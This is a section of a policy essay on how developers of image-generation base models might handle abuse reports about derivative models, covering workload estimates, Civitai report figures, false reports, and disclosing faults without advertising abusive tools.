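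### Burden, false reports and publicity

Handling reports sent to a public contact may take less time than developers fear, because a base model's developer would hear only about its own models and their derivatives. If it received 40 reports a month and spent 90 minutes on each, the work would take 60 hours a month, well under one full-time job. Civitai received 710,256 user reports in about a year, or roughly 1,900 a day, and said moderation tools took up about a quarter of its development time. But Civitai hosts models and images from a huge number of strangers, and its total covers every kind of violation.

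Some reports will be false or malicious, for example from someone who wants a rival's model removed. Civitai's figures don't show how many. It banned 21,842 accounts, or one for every 33 reports, but several reports can concern the same account and many violations don't lead to a ban. O'Brien, Ee and Williams separate false alarms from alerts that are accurate but harmless. If a performer sells an adapter of herself, a report about it is accurate but harmless, and the developer should record her consent so that the next complaint doesn't restart the process. In other cases, the developer's notice to the host should state only what the developer has checked and ask the host to hide the file while the uploader responds.

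A more serious worry is that a warning about an abusive tool can also advertise it. Civitai has hesitated to add child-safety information to its model pages, partly because this could guide abusers to models without proper safeguards. Developers can avoid most of the problem by sending the names and hashes of abusive derivatives to hosts privately and publishing only totals.

An advisory about a faulty base model is harder to keep harmless because it has to name the model. Before publishing it, the developer can prepare a replacement, tell hosts about the fault and give them a few days to act. The advisory should describe the fault in general terms, without the prompts that trigger it. Some abusers will still learn which old version to look for, but they already trade this information among themselves, while the companies and hobbyists who build on the model may have no other way to learn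 about the fault.
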